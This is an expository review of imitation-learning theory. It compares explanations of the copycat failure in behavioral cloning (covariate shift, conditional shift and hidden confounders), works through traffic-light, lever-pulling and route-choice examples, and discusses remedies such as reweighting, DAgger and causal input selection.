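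The closest related work is *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021), which traces the copycat problem to a shortage of changepoints, the frames in which the expert's behavior changes. Giving those frames more weight reduced the problem. The frames at the start and end of a stop are changepoints, so this result supports the idea that existing demonstrations can be enough. But the weights come from the demonstrations, without a simulator or an estimate of which states the learner will visit, so ALICE's distinctive step remains untested on this failure.

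### The concession on hidden confounders

Spencer and colleagues concede that an unobserved confounder would lead to poor performance even with infinite data. They call the result covariate shift, but under the definitions used here it is conditional shift. Suppose glare hides a pedestrian from the camera but not from the driver. In the recordings, a lit indicator is then evidence that somebody may be in the road, and braking is often right. Once the policy is in control, a lit indicator is evidence only that the policy braked. The distribution of the right action has changed for the same image and indicator, so weights computed from the observations cannot repair the policy in general.

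The three regimes obscure the difference between limited model capacity and partial observability because both count as reasons why the expert is not realizable. A network that is too small and a camera obscured by glare both leave an error of ε, but only the small network can improve by becoming more accurate on some of the same inputs and less accurate on others.

### Which inputs mislead a finite learner

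The causal side's main reply is that consistency describes a limit no real dataset reaches. De Haan and colleagues trained clones on datasets of different sizes. Without the planted cue, reward approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. With the cue, the clones needed many more demonstrations to get the same reward, or never got it within the range tested. On MountainCar and Hopper, the comparison policies had random noise in place of the previous action, so both policies had the same number of inputs and the difference must come from what the extra input contained. The consistency theorem is compatible with this result but doesn't explain why clones need so many more demonstrations when the extra input is the previous action than when it is noise.

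Spencer and colleagues' own explanation is that the previous action is predictive and feeds back, while noise does neither. Whether an input feeds back is also a causal question, but it concerns what the policy's actions change rather than what the expert looks at. Both accounts attribute the failure in the brake-light case to the same input. They differ when the expert relies on an input that also feeds back, such as the previous action at the yellow light. The causal account implies keeping that input, while the feedback account predicts that it will cause trouble. They also differ on nuisance variables that the policy cannot affect, such as irrelevant cubes on a table. The feedback account predicts no feedback-driven failure there, though the policy may still fail if somebody moves the cubes.

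Other researchers look at how networks learn. *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) treats the copycat problem as shortcut learning, the tendency of networks to settle on an easy solution instead of the intended one. Extrapolation is an easy solution when scenes and actions change smoothly. In *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2022), Wen, Qian and colleagues, including Jayaraman from the 2019 paper, give the network a better shortcut by adding a rough estimate of the action, computed from the inputs they consider most relevant, such as the latest video frames. In simulated robot control and driving, this worked better than several methods of feature selection and data augmentation. They argue on theoretical grounds that training then favors the better shortcut because it is simpler. If so, whether an input misleads a finite learner depends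 partly on how easy the input is to learn, which neither a causal graph nor a consistency theorem measures.

### Realizable experts and finite data

The analysis by Foster and colleagues supports the easy regime without assuming unlimited data. Take n demonstrations from a deterministic expert whose policy belongs to a finite class Π, and let the total reward of a run lie between 0 and R. With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy that minimizes the logarithmic loss falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

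8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n.

For a class of 550 policies and 95% confidence, the logarithm is about 10, so 8,000 demonstrations guarantee a shortfall of at most 1% of R, however long the run is. Neural networks form far larger classes, so the formula is more useful for showing how the shortfall scales than for calculating its size.

The proof avoids compounding by counting runs instead of frames. Let q be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree at least once in a run. They take the same actions until they first disagree, so q is the same whichever is in control. The shortfall is therefore at most Rq, and moving from the demonstrations to deployment adds nothing to this bound.

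A policy that follows the brake light may err in only one recorded frame in a thousand, but it errs at the start of every stop, so q is close to 1 on any route with a stop. Its held-out error is therefore low per frame but high per run. With a realizable expert and enough demonstrations, minimizing the logarithmic loss would rule out such a policy. If the policy still relies on the light, the cause must be limited data, a restricted policy class or imperfect training, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis.

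But human drivers don't always brake at the same moment, and Foster and colleagues prove a weaker result for experts with random behavior. The shortfall can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, and when every decision earns reward, the number of demonstrations needed can grow with the square of the run's length. In the worst case, querying the expert during training doesn't help. They also leave a thorough study of experts outside the policy class to later work, so we can conclude little from their results about the Goldilocks and hard regimes.

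With continuous actions, counting disagreements is no longer useful. A learner that estimates a smooth function from n exact samples can come within about 1/n of it but will almost never match it exactly, so q stays at 1. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie construct control problems with a smooth, deterministic expert that the learner can represent. The systems are stable both with the expert in control and with no control, so disturbances die out. Even so, if a method returns a smooth policy, with or without state-independent noise, its deployed error can grow in proportion to 1.05^T times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. Over 100 decisions, 1.05^T is about 130.

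A one-dimensional version shows the mechanism, although the system in it is unstable when left alone. Let x be the distance from the expert's path and u_t the action, with

x_(t+1) = ξρx_t + u_t,

where ρ is greater than 1 and ξ is either 1 or −1. The demonstrations stay at x = 0, so they don't reveal the sign of ξ. Near zero, a smooth policy acts roughly like u_t = kx_t, which multiplies the error at each step by k + ρ or by k − ρ. Whatever the value of k, at least one of these has a magnitude of ρ or more, and for that sign a small initial error grows exponentially.

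The learner in these problems sees the full state and has no nuisance variable to mislead it, but it lacks support because the demonstrations don't show how to act away from the expert's path. Spencer and colleagues include full support in their consistency argument but not in their definition of the easy regime, where ε is exactly zero and the learner never leaves the path. Support matters whenever ε is positive. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert's states are spread widely enough and the expert's policy keeps the system stable.

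In their simulations, the clone performed worse in deployment as training continued, even though its validation loss fell. Prediction can therefore improve while control worsens, even without a misleading input. Attributing this pattern to a particular input, as de Haan and colleagues do, requires training the policy with and without that input and comparing the two in deployment.

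## The case that hidden information decides the matter

According to the third position, the classification depends on whether the expert could see something the learner can't. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues hold this view, and they class the 2019 experiments of de Haan and colleagues as covariate shift because the learner's inputs included everything the expert used. They and others argue that when the inputs lack something the expert used, even a perfect copy of the expert's recorded behavior can fail.

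### What a learner with less information can copy

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, call an expert's performance imitable if a learner can use the recordings and a causal graph to compute a policy that gets the same distribution of results as the expert. The policy must do this in every environment compatible with the graph and the recordings, and the learner never sees the reward.

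Their first theorem is that cloning reproduces the expert's results when the learner sees every direct cause of the expert's action and no hidden variable affects that action. The theorem concerns exact probabilities, so it describes unlimited data, as does Spencer and colleagues' consistency argument. It doesn't rule out a learner relying on a brake light in a finite dataset.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with drones that film highway traffic. The drone records the speeds and positions of the cars, but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also uses. In a simplified version, the traffic and the tail light each take one of two values, independently and with equal probability. For each combination, one of the driver's two possible actions earns a reward of 1 and the other earns 0. The driver sees both variables and always earns 1. A clone that sees only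 the traffic matches the drivers' frequencies exactly, choosing each action half the time, and averages 0.5. No policy based on the traffic alone does better.

This example involves a single decision, and both the traffic and the distribution of the driver's action in each traffic situation are the same in training and use. The clone fails because its choices, unlike the driver's, do not depend on the light. Hidden information can therefore do harm without covariate shift or conditional shift.

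Some hidden information is harmless. Suppose the tail light influences the driver's choice but has no other effect on the result. The driver's reaction to it is then equivalent to a coin toss, which the clone can imitate with a coin toss of its own. Zhang and colleagues generalize this with the π-backdoor criterion, a test on the graph:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action.
2. Choose a set of the learner's inputs.
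3. Check whether, given those inputs, the action and the result are independent in the remaining graph.

The highway example fails the test because the tail light influences both the driver's action and the result, and none of the learner's inputs blocks that link. Zhang and colleagues call such a hidden variable an unobserved confounder. They prove that the learner can match the expert's performance if and only if some set of its inputs passes the test, and that it should then clone the expert using only that set. When no set passes, there is an environment with that graph in which no policy matches the expert, although the probabilities in a particular set of recordings may still make imitation possible.

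A missing sensor can also be harmless if other inputs make up for it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a learner without a microphone. In this example, the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds, so a learner with cameras on all of them can match the driver. Without the side camera, every policy the learner could follow scores 0.5, while the driver scores 1.

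### Why a sequence of decisions is harder

Kumor and colleagues use another example to show that testing each decision separately isn't enough. The example amounts to a game with two hidden coins, each showing 0 or 1. The expert sees the first coin and plays its value. Both players then learn whether the coins differ (1 if they do, 0 if not), and the expert plays that value as the second action. A player wins if the two actions and the second coin add up to an even number, so the expert always wins.

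The learner can't see the first coin, so it has to guess the first action, and it then wins half the time whatever it does next. In the recordings, the expert's first action equals the first coin, so that action and the second clue together reveal the second coin. When the learner has chosen the first action itself, the same two inputs give no information about the second coin.

This game wrongly passes the standard extension of the backdoor test to several decisions. Kumor and colleagues' version works backwards from the last decision and, at each step, assumes that the learner will make all the later ones. It also allows a decision to fail the test if later decisions remove its effect on the result. They prove that this criterion is necessary and sufficient. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) still bases its treatment of cloning on a graphical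 condition of this kind.

### Past actions as false evidence

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes the same mistake in sequence models, such as large language models, used for control. A model that acts by predicting the next action from the history treats past actions as evidence about the task. The expert's actions are good evidence because the expert knew the task, but the model's own actions reflect only its guesses. Treating them as the expert's gives the model a false belief, which the paper calls a delusion.

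*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies this in a problem taken from Ortega and colleagues. A player repeatedly pulls one of K levers, and one lever, c, is correct for the whole episode. The expert knows c and pulls it with probability 1 − ε_exp, and otherwise pulls another lever at random. After each pull, a signal indicates whether the lever was correct, but the signal is wrong with probability ε_obs. The learner sees the pulls and signals but not c.

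A clone given the whole history behaves as though its belief about c were

p_off(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Π_i π_E(a_i | c) · p(signal_i | a_i, c),

where π_E(a_i | c) is the probability that the expert would make pull a_i if c were correct. If the learner made the pulls itself, that factor should be absent:

p_on(c | history) ∝ p(c) · Π_i p(signal_i | a_i, c).

The second formula treats each pull as an intervention, in the do-operator sense, so only the signal after a pull carries information about c.

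Suppose there are five levers, ε_exp is 0.2 and ε_obs is 0.3. The clone pulls lever 1 at random and gets a negative signal. The probability that lever 1 is correct should fall from 0.20 to about 0.10. But the expert pulls the correct lever with probability 0.8 and any particular wrong one with probability 0.05, so the clone also treats its own pull as 16 to 1 evidence for lever 1. The probability it assigns to lever 1 instead rises to about 0.63, and it will probably pull lever 1 again and treat that pull as further evidence.

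With these settings, Swamy and colleagues' clone kept pulling the lever it had first picked at random, a behavior they call latching. It was therefore right in only one episode in five, even after 2,000 pulls. A learner using the second formula matched the expert.

In their simulations, small changes in the error rates could make latching appear or disappear, which follows from the formulas. With the settings above, each repeated pull of a wrong lever multiplies the odds of that lever over the correct one by 16, while the signals divide them by only about 1.4 on geometric average. If the signals were wrong 1% of the time, they would divide the odds by about 90, and the clone would stop pulling that lever. A less accurate expert also reduces latching, because its pulls are weaker evidence. At ε_exp = 0.8, the expert pulls all five levers equally often, and the two formulas agree.

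Swamy and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Spencer and colleagues' paper, describe the consequence of missing context as covariate shift. That is correct if the input includes both the history and the hidden lever c, because the expert's response to that pair never changes. But the learner sees only the history, and the expert's response given the history alone does change, which makes it conditional shift. After a pull of lever 1 and a negative signal, the expert in the recordings pulls lever 1 again about 52% of the time. If the learner made the first pull at random and the expert then took over, that figure would be about 12%. Reweighting the recordings could correct for the difference, but the weights would depend on c, which the recordings omit.

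### Training on the learner's own histories

On-policy methods, such as DAgger and GAIL, let the learner act during training. Off-policy methods, in Swamy and colleagues' sense, use only the expert's recordings, as cloning does. Their main theorems assume:

- a hidden context that stays the same throughout an episode
- a history that eventually reveals enough about the context
- a policy class that contains a policy able to match the expert eventually

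Their constant H, like u in the earlier bounds, limits how much performance one mistake can lose if the expert then takes over. As runs get longer, the average shortfall per step of a method like DAgger is at most ε_on · H, where ε_on is the error that remains late in a run on the learner's own histories. If that error goes to zero and H is finite, the learner matches the expert's average performance. The corresponding bound for cloning sums the errors from every step, including the early ones, when the learner can't yet infer the context. Swamy and colleagues prove that this bound is tight for some problems, where a clone's error on the expert's histories goes to zero but its early mistakes still reduce its performance throughout the run.

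This is more hopeful than the impossibility results of Zhang and Kumor because the learner can recover the missing information from the history. It cannot do so when the context changes at every step and leaves only a brief trace.

Swamy and colleagues also trained two simulated robots to run at a target speed that only the expert could see. In HalfCheetah, the learner was told only whether it was above or below the target, and in Ant, it was told the target at step 200. Giving the clone the last five steps of history lowered its average reward on both robots. The same history did not sharply lower DAgger's reward, and by step 1,000 it helped DAgger predict the expert's actions more accurately. These averages come from four training runs per method.

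Based on their proofs, Swamy and colleagues doubt that methods that learn only from recordings can have strong guarantees for the copycat problem. But their lower bound applies only to some problems, and their own clone succeeded when the levers' signals were reliable enough.

According to *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift*, Vuorio and colleagues (2022) also treat past actions as interventions and need feedback from the expert during training. *Causal Imitation Learning under Temporally Correlated Noise*, a 2022 paper by Swamy and colleagues, deals with hidden disturbances that persist from one expert action to the next. Its method learns from recordings alone, using an instrumental variable, a quantity that influences the learner's inputs but is unrelated to the disturbance.

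### When the hidden variable changes between training and use

In the examples so far, the hidden variable has the same distribution in training and in use. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, allow that distribution to change. The recordings omit the variable, but their learner can see it in use.

Suppose an expert recommends film A to 70% of viewers and film B to the rest, and the recordings omit the viewers' ages. The same recordings would result if 70% of the viewers were young and the young got film A, or if 30% were young and the old got film A. A learner that chooses the wrong explanation gives every viewer the wrong film. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that such a pair of explanations always exists if the hidden context (here, age) doesn't affect how the state changes and there are at least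 as many contexts as actions. If the context affects how the state changes but not the reward, the learner can succeed by matching how often the expert visits each state and takes each action there, provided the recordings include every context it meets in use. A learner that receives rewards can reach the best policy even when the context affects both the reward and how the state changes.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) gives the most direct argument that this kind of failure is separate from covariate shift. It distinguishes states that the recordings don't cover from confounders, which are hidden variables that influence both observations and actions. Methods robust to covariate shift handle the uncovered states by assuming that the right action for each observation stays the same. Confounding breaks that assumption when the hidden variable's distribution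 changes.

In one example, a robot chooses between an exposed route and a sheltered one. The exposed route always succeeds in calm weather and always fails in wind, while the sheltered route succeeds three times in four whatever the weather. Nobody can observe the wind directly. It blows a quarter of the time in the demonstrations, so the two routes succeed equally often on average. The expert takes whichever route it is facing, which is the sheltered one two thirds of the time. The learner doesn't know which way it faces, but it has a compass whose reading reverses in wind.

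The compass helps predict the expert's route. When it points to the exposed route, the expert takes that route with probability 3/5, and when it points to the sheltered route, the expert follows it with probability 6/7. A clone that always predicts the sheltered route is wrong a third of the time, while one that follows the compass is wrong a quarter of the time. But following the compass leads the robot onto the exposed route more often when the wind blows, whereas the expert's choice does not depend on the wind. In use, the wind blows three quarters of the time.

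| Policy | Inputs | Success with the training wind | Success with the wind in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Goal side, own direction | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone, matching the expert's frequencies | Goal side | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| Clone, choosing the most likely action | Goal side | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Clone, matching the expert's frequencies | Goal side, compass | 0.721 | 0.517 |
| Clone, choosing the most likely action | Goal side, compass | 0.688 | 0.396 |

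These probabilities are exact, so limited data isn't a factor. The problem has only one step, so errors can't compound, and every combination of inputs and actions occurs in the demonstrations. The extra input still lowers held-out error and makes performance worse, which is the pattern that started the dispute.

Bayes' rule shows how the probabilities of the expert's actions, given the compass reading, change in the stronger wind. When the compass points to the exposed route, the probability that the expert takes it falls from 3/5 to 1/7. When the compass points to the sheltered route, the probability that the expert takes it falls from 6/7 to 2/5. The more likely action therefore reverses for both readings.

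The goal side alone satisfies the backdoor criterion, but the compass does not, because the compass is a collider, a variable that two others influence. The robot's direction and the wind are independent, but for any given compass reading, knowing one determines the other. Using the compass therefore links the expert's action to the chance of success through the robot's direction and the wind.

### Why reweighting returns the same policy

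Tagor and colleagues then prove that no weighting of the observations can repair the clone that uses the compass. Let C(z, w) be its average error at goal side z and compass reading w. A reweighted training objective has the form

Σ d(z, w) · C(z, w), with every weight d(z, w) ≥ 0.

The action at one observation affects only that observation's term. Choosing the expert's most frequent action at every observation therefore minimizes each term, and with it the sum for any weights. This policy also minimizes the largest sum over any family of weightings, which is the objective of worst-case methods. All of these methods can return the policy that follows the compass, whose success rate is 0.396.

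The proof applies to cloning and to Seo and colleagues' method, and its reasoning extends to the reweighting version of ALICE. The proof requires a policy class flexible enough to choose an action separately for each observation. It doesn't cover methods that use other information, such as the next states that ALICE's second version tries to match.

The policy's actions do not cause the change in the wind. The example therefore shows that confounding can cause a failure that weighting cannot fix, but it doesn't show that the brake-light failure is of this kind. Spencer and colleagues concede that hidden confounders can make cloning fail even with unlimited data, which is consistent with the example.

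### Choosing the right inputs doesn't stop errors compounding

Tagor and colleagues call the two problems orthogonal because a remedy for one doesn't solve the other. They tested this with simulated robots in mazes. Hidden wind affected the compass of a four-legged "ant", and hidden tremors affected a humanoid's vibration sensor. The wind or tremors changed between training and the final test. Plain behavioral cloning (BC) used these sensors, while causal BC ignored them because it uses only inputs that the graph marks as safe.

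| Maze | Average steps in a successful expert run | Expert's success | Plain cloning | Causal BC | Causal BC relative to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, medium | 301 | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 88.9% |
| Ant, large | 648 | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 71.2% |
| Humanoid, medium | 976 | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 30.8% |
| Humanoid, large | 1,463 | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 114% |

Tagor and colleagues blame compounding error for the fall from 88.9% to 71.2% to 30.8%. In the large ant maze, Causal BC followed the expert's path at first, then drifted into places that the demonstrations didn't cover. The comparison between the two ant mazes is cleaner, because in the third row the robot changes as well as the distance. The last row doesn't fit the trend, but its difference between 7% and 8% means little, because the expert rarely succeeded there and the learners had only 100 test episodes.

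Two methods that combined the safe inputs with practice in the environment did better. One of them, Causal IQ-Learn, succeeded in 58.9% of episodes in the large ant maze, slightly more than the expert. Practice alone didn't solve the problem, since the same method without the graph's restrictions scored zero in both ant mazes.

Whether the compass helped or hurt depended on how badly the wind distorted it. At 15% of the full distortion, GAIL in the medium ant maze succeeded 80.5% of the time with the compass and 76.6% without it. At full distortion, the version with the compass scored zero. Excluding a suspect input therefore discards useful information when the distortion is mild.

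While the wind was the same as in the demonstrations, the methods that included practice in the environment performed about equally well with and without the compass, so trial runs did not reveal the problem. The failure that de Haan and colleagues reported, by contrast, appears as soon as the clone takes control.

### Who supplies the graph

All the methods based on the backdoor criterion need a causal graph, which Tagor and colleagues list as a limitation. If the graph omits an arrow from a hidden variable to the expert's action, an unsafe set of inputs can pass the test. Tagor and colleagues knew the graph because they built the mazes. For a real robot, someone would have to know what affects each sensor and what the expert was responding to, and it is hard to list what the expert noticed but nobody recorded.

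This weakens the position more as a practical method than as a diagnosis. The proof about reweighting is valid and the lever-pulling clone latches whether or not anyone knows the graph. But when a real policy fails, an engineer without the graph can't easily tell whether the cause is hidden information, too little data or compounding error.

Other approaches don't need the graph, but they have other requirements. Instrumental variables need assumptions about the form or duration of the hidden disturbance. On-policy training needs an expert to query or an environment to practice in. It can correct latching, but it doesn't protect against a later change in the hidden variable, because the learner practices under the old conditions. In the ant mazes with the compass fully distorted, ordinary GAIL, which is on-policy, also scored zero at the standard time limit.

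*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* uses noisy measurements to estimate how the expert would act, averaged over the hidden variable, if the visible state were set by intervention. The resulting policy is unaffected by changes in the sensors but still depends on how common each hidden value is. The method needs no rewards or expert queries, but it assumes a causal graph.

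## One example under three readings

A small model shows where the three positions agree and where they differ. Its numbers are illustrative and don't describe a real car.

A traffic light is red or green and changes with probability 0.05 at each step. The expert brakes exactly when it is red. The learner's input is its own previous action and a camera signal that matches the light 90% of the time, with independent errors. In the recordings, the previous action is the expert's, which was correct for the light one step earlier and so matches the current light 95% of the time.

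The copier is a policy that always repeats its previous action. Once it is in control, its action never changes while the light keeps changing, so in the long run its action matches the light half the time. The table gives the share of steps in each situation.

| Previous action | Camera signal | In the recordings | With the copier in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the light | Right | 0.855 | 0.45 |
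| Matches the light | Wrong | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Differs from the light | Right | 0.045 | 0.45 |
| Differs from the light | Wrong | 0.005 | 0.05 |

The policy that copies the previous action is wrong in the last two rows, which make up 5% of the recordings. A policy that follows the camera is wrong in 10% of them. When the two inputs disagree, the previous action is right more often: it is right and the camera wrong in 9.5% of the recordings, while the reverse is true in 4.5%. When the inputs agree, both policies do the same thing, so the policy with the lowest held-out error ignores the camera.

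When deployed, the copier is wrong half the time, while the camera policy is still wrong 10% of the time. Adding the previous action to the input halved the held-out error but made the deployed error five times as large. In a run of 100 steps that starts with the right action, the copier makes 45.5 mistakes on average, the same number Kääriäinen's formula gives for an error rate of 0.05.

These figures are for a clone that always takes the more likely action. A clone that instead samples actions from its predicted probabilities errs in about 7% of recorded frames and 18% of steps in use. Without the previous action as an input, it errs 18% of the time in both. The extra input therefore makes this clone's held-out error misleadingly low but doesn't raise its long-run error rate in use.

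The three readings differ only in whether the camera signal's 10% error comes from too little training data, a network that can't recognize the light reliably, or a sensor that doesn't record it reliably.

### Too little data

Suppose the image shows the light clearly and the policy class includes a policy that recognizes it perfectly. The 90% then measures how well the network has learned to recognize the light so far. A perfect policy makes no errors on the recordings, while the copier errs whenever the light has just changed, in about 50 frames out of 1,000. With enough data, training that finds the best fit will therefore not select the copier. Spencer and colleagues call this the easy regime. *Shaking the foundations* reaches a similar conclusion from the causal side, that an observation that implicitly contains the hidden variable reduces the problem to the fully observed case.

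The improvement comes suddenly, when the network's accuracy at recognizing the light, q, passes 0.95. Above that point, 0.05q is greater than 0.95(1 − q), so following the camera beats copying. At 94% accuracy, the policy that does best on the recordings still copies and errs half the time in use. At 96%, it follows the camera and errs 4% of the time.

Accuracy rises from 90% to 94%, but the held-out error rate and deployed performance do not change. The logarithmic loss does fall, from 0.17 to 0.13 bits per frame, because it also depends on how much probability the policy gives each action.

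### A network that cannot recognize the light

Now suppose the image shows the light, but no network in the class recognizes it more than 90% of the time, however much data it is trained on. The right action for each combination of image and previous action is the same in the recordings as when the network is in use, so the problem is covariate shift.

The previous action differs from the light in 5% of recorded steps and 50% of the copier's steps, so the density ratio is 10 in those states and about 0.53 in the others. An expert who takes over after a mistake acts correctly at once, so each mistake adds only one wrong step and u = 1. The Goldilocks bound is therefore 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 mistakes per step, which equals the copier's error rate because all of its mistakes occur in states where the ratio is 10.

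*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) uses the term misspecification error for the error that remains because the policy class doesn't contain the expert's policy. A better algorithm or more computation can't reduce it. In this example, it is the camera policy's 10% error. The copier's other 40 percentage points of error come from fitting the policy to the wrong mixture of states, which reweighting can correct.

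Multiplying the recorded shares by the density ratio gives the shares with the copier in control. When the two inputs differ, the odds favor the camera by 9 to 1. Reweighting favors the camera if the previous action differs from the light in more than 10% of the weighted frames. With the camera policy in control, they differ in 14% of the weighted frames, so ALICE would keep that policy in later rounds.

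This works only if the weights are accurate. Suppose the classifier that estimates the density ratio, like the policy, sees only the previous action and the 90% signal. Its best estimate is about 3.6 where the inputs disagree and 0.58 where they agree. All frames with the same disagreement then get the same weight, so the odds still favor copying by 19 to 9. The average error in the weights, γ in ALICE's guarantee, is 0.67, which makes the guarantee useless. ALICE therefore needs better information to compute the weights than the policy uses to act. A simulator could supply it from its record of the light, and in the demonstrations the expert's action reveals the light.

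Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, study learners that can't represent their expert's policy, such as small language models trained to reproduce the outputs of larger ones. Their algorithm, OVI, queries the expert for actions in states the learner reaches. It requires a network that can represent the expert's value function, which gives the total reward expected after each possible action if the expert then takes over. This can be easier than representing the expert's policy. They prove that without further assumptions, a learner limited to recordings of the expert can't get the same benefit.

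In simulated control tasks, OVI did better than cloning and DAgger, especially when the learner's network was much narrower than the expert's. Part of the advantage comes from situations where several actions are equally good, because the learner doesn't have to predict which one the expert would choose. In the traffic-light example, only one action is right at each step, so representing the values is as hard as recognizing the light.

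### An input that lacks the light

In the last reading, the input's only information about the light is the noisy signal. Suppose the signal is green and the previous action was to brake. In the recordings, the probability that the light is red is then 0.095/0.14, or 0.68. With the copier in control, it is 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. The right action for the same input has changed, so this is conditional shift.

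The copier's belief is a delusion in the sense of *Shaking the foundations*, because the copier treats its own decision to brake as 19 to 1 evidence of a red light. Treating the action as an intervention removes that evidence, so only the camera policy remains.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* warns that clones trained on noisy measurements can be brittle when the measurement process or the hidden dynamics change. Neither has changed in this example, since the camera is as accurate as before and the light changes as often. However, the previous action now comes from the learner instead of the expert.

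The inputs disagree in 14% of recorded steps and 50% of the copier's steps, so the density ratio over inputs is at most about 3.6. Multiplying this by the training error rate of 5% gives a covariate-shift bound of about 18%, but the copier's actual error rate is 50%. The bound fails because it requires the copier's error rate on a given input to be the same in training and in use. When the inputs disagree, that rate rises from 32% in training to 90% in use.

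Reweighting also gives the wrong ranking. In the situations the copier meets, weights based on the inputs predict error rates of 16% for the copier and 34% for the camera policy, but the true rates are 50% and 10%. No other weights on the inputs would help, because copying is the most likely expert action at every combination of inputs. Tagor and colleagues give the same reason in the route-choice example.

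Their proof doesn't cover weights that depend on the expert's action. In this example, the previous action differs from the light in exactly the frames where the expert has just switched between braking and driving. Giving those frames more than 2.1 times the weight of the others restores the camera policy, though above 171 times the policy would act against both inputs when they agree. The changepoint weights in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* can therefore succeed where weights that depend only on the inputs fail, because the expert's action contains information about the light that the inputs lack.

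DAgger works whether the information is missing or the network is too weak to use it. Suppose the first round doubles the dataset by adding steps from the copier, labeled by the expert. The previous action then differs from the light in 27.5% of the combined data, which is above the 10% threshold, so the next policy follows the camera.

*Shaking the foundations* notes that DAgger's advantage over cloning shrinks if the learner can predict the expert's actions exactly. It describes expert labels as necessary when there are hidden variables, because a larger model or dataset doesn't remove the bias. That claim is too strong for this example, where removing the previous action produces the same policy without new labels.

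None of these remedies makes the learner as good as the expert. Like the highway example of Zhang and colleagues, this example fails their backdoor test. A longer memory helps a little. A policy that follows the latest camera signal, unless both of the previous two signals disagree with it, errs about 7% of the time.

### What each remedy predicts

The table shows the deployed error rate that each explanation predicts, starting from a copier that errs 50% of the time.

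| Remedy | Too little data | Network too weak | Light missing from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| More recordings | Falls to 0% | Stays at 50% | Stays at 50% |
| Larger network | No change expected without more data | Falls to 0% if the network recognizes the light perfectly | Stays at 50% |
| Reweighting by the density ratio | 10%, and unnecessary with enough data | 10% if the weights reflect the true light | Stays at 50% if the weights depend only on the inputs |
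| Removing the previous action | 10%, then 0% with more data | 10% | 10% |
| Expert labels on the learner's states | 10%, then 0% with more labels | 10% | 10% |

The last two remedies help under all three explanations, so their success can't show which one is correct. De Haan and colleagues tested both kinds, using a mask search to remove the planted cue and DAgger to add expert labels. To find out why the clone failed, an experimenter also has to vary the amount of data, the network size or the weights.

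The predicted effect of removing the previous action depends on the expert ignoring that action. If the expert uses it, as the driver in Spencer and colleagues' example might at the yellow light, removing it creates a new case of missing information.

A larger network doesn't help when the light is missing, even if it can process a long history. Tagor and colleagues point out that a sequence model trained on the full history still uses every input, and that its training objective does not discourage it from using a misleading input that predicts well.

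### Whether information is missing or merely unused

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the difference between missing and unused information precise. Its example is an intercepted encrypted message. In Shannon's theory, the message contains a lot of information about the sender's plans because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but a reader who can't decrypt it learns almost nothing.

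For a family V of permitted models, they define

H_V(Y | X) = the lowest expected value of −log f[x](y) over all models f in V,

where f[x](y) is the probability that model f gives to outcome y after seeing x. The usable information that X gives about Y is

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the model sees no input. If V contains every possible model, this equals Shannon's mutual information.

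In the traffic-light example, the color of the light provides one bit of information. If the image shows the light but the network identifies its color correctly only 90% of the time, the image contains the full bit, but the network can use only 0.53 bits. If the input contains only a noisy signal that matches the color 90% of the time, it contains 0.53 bits, and the network can use all of them. The previous action provides 0.71 bits in the recordings, so it is the better predictor in both cases.

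The policy's behavior is also the same in both cases, so the engineer has to try other models. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the family of models can't raise H_V(Y | X). If a larger network gets a lower loss on plentiful held-out data, the smaller one was leaving information unused. If the loss doesn't improve, the engineer can conclude much less, because a still larger or different network might succeed, as a codebreaker might with the encrypted message.

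The engineer should also track the logarithmic loss, because the error rate alone would not show the improvement from 90% to 94% accuracy and could suggest that the image contained no more useful information.

Another test is to show people the learner's images and ask what color the light is. If they can tell, the images contain that information, but if they can't, a network might still find a cue that people overlook.

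The question is easier to answer when the expert is a program. A small language model can receive the same text as the larger model it learns from, so any shortfall comes from the small model or its training. In robotics, engineers often train an expert in simulation with access to the full state, then use it to teach a learner that receives only part of that state. Swamy and colleagues cite examples in driving and legged locomotion. The engineers know what they withheld, although the learner might infer some of it from other inputs.

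Existing results can also narrow the possibilities. Spencer and colleagues report that they repeated experiments in which earlier papers had found clones that performed poorly, and got reasonable results with stronger optimization and different model classes. Better training can't supply information that the input lacks, so missing information can't have been the main cause of those failures.

### How much of the dispute is about words

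Part of the disagreement is about whether to calculate the density ratio over states or over the learner's inputs. Swamy and colleagues call withheld information "one instance of model misspecification", and Spencer and colleagues classify it the same way. In their terms, a learner with a noisy sensor is restricted to policies that depend only on the sensor's output.

The traffic-light example is consistent with that usage. If the state includes the true light, the density ratio is 10 and the bound of 0.5 holds even when the input lacks the light. If we consider only the learner's inputs, as Tagor and colleagues do, the ratio is 3.6, the right action for each input changes, and the bound fails. Both calculations are correct, so whether the failure is covariate shift depends on which variables we consider.

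The label "causal misidentification" doesn't separate the cases either, because the copier meets the definition of de Haan and colleagues in all three.

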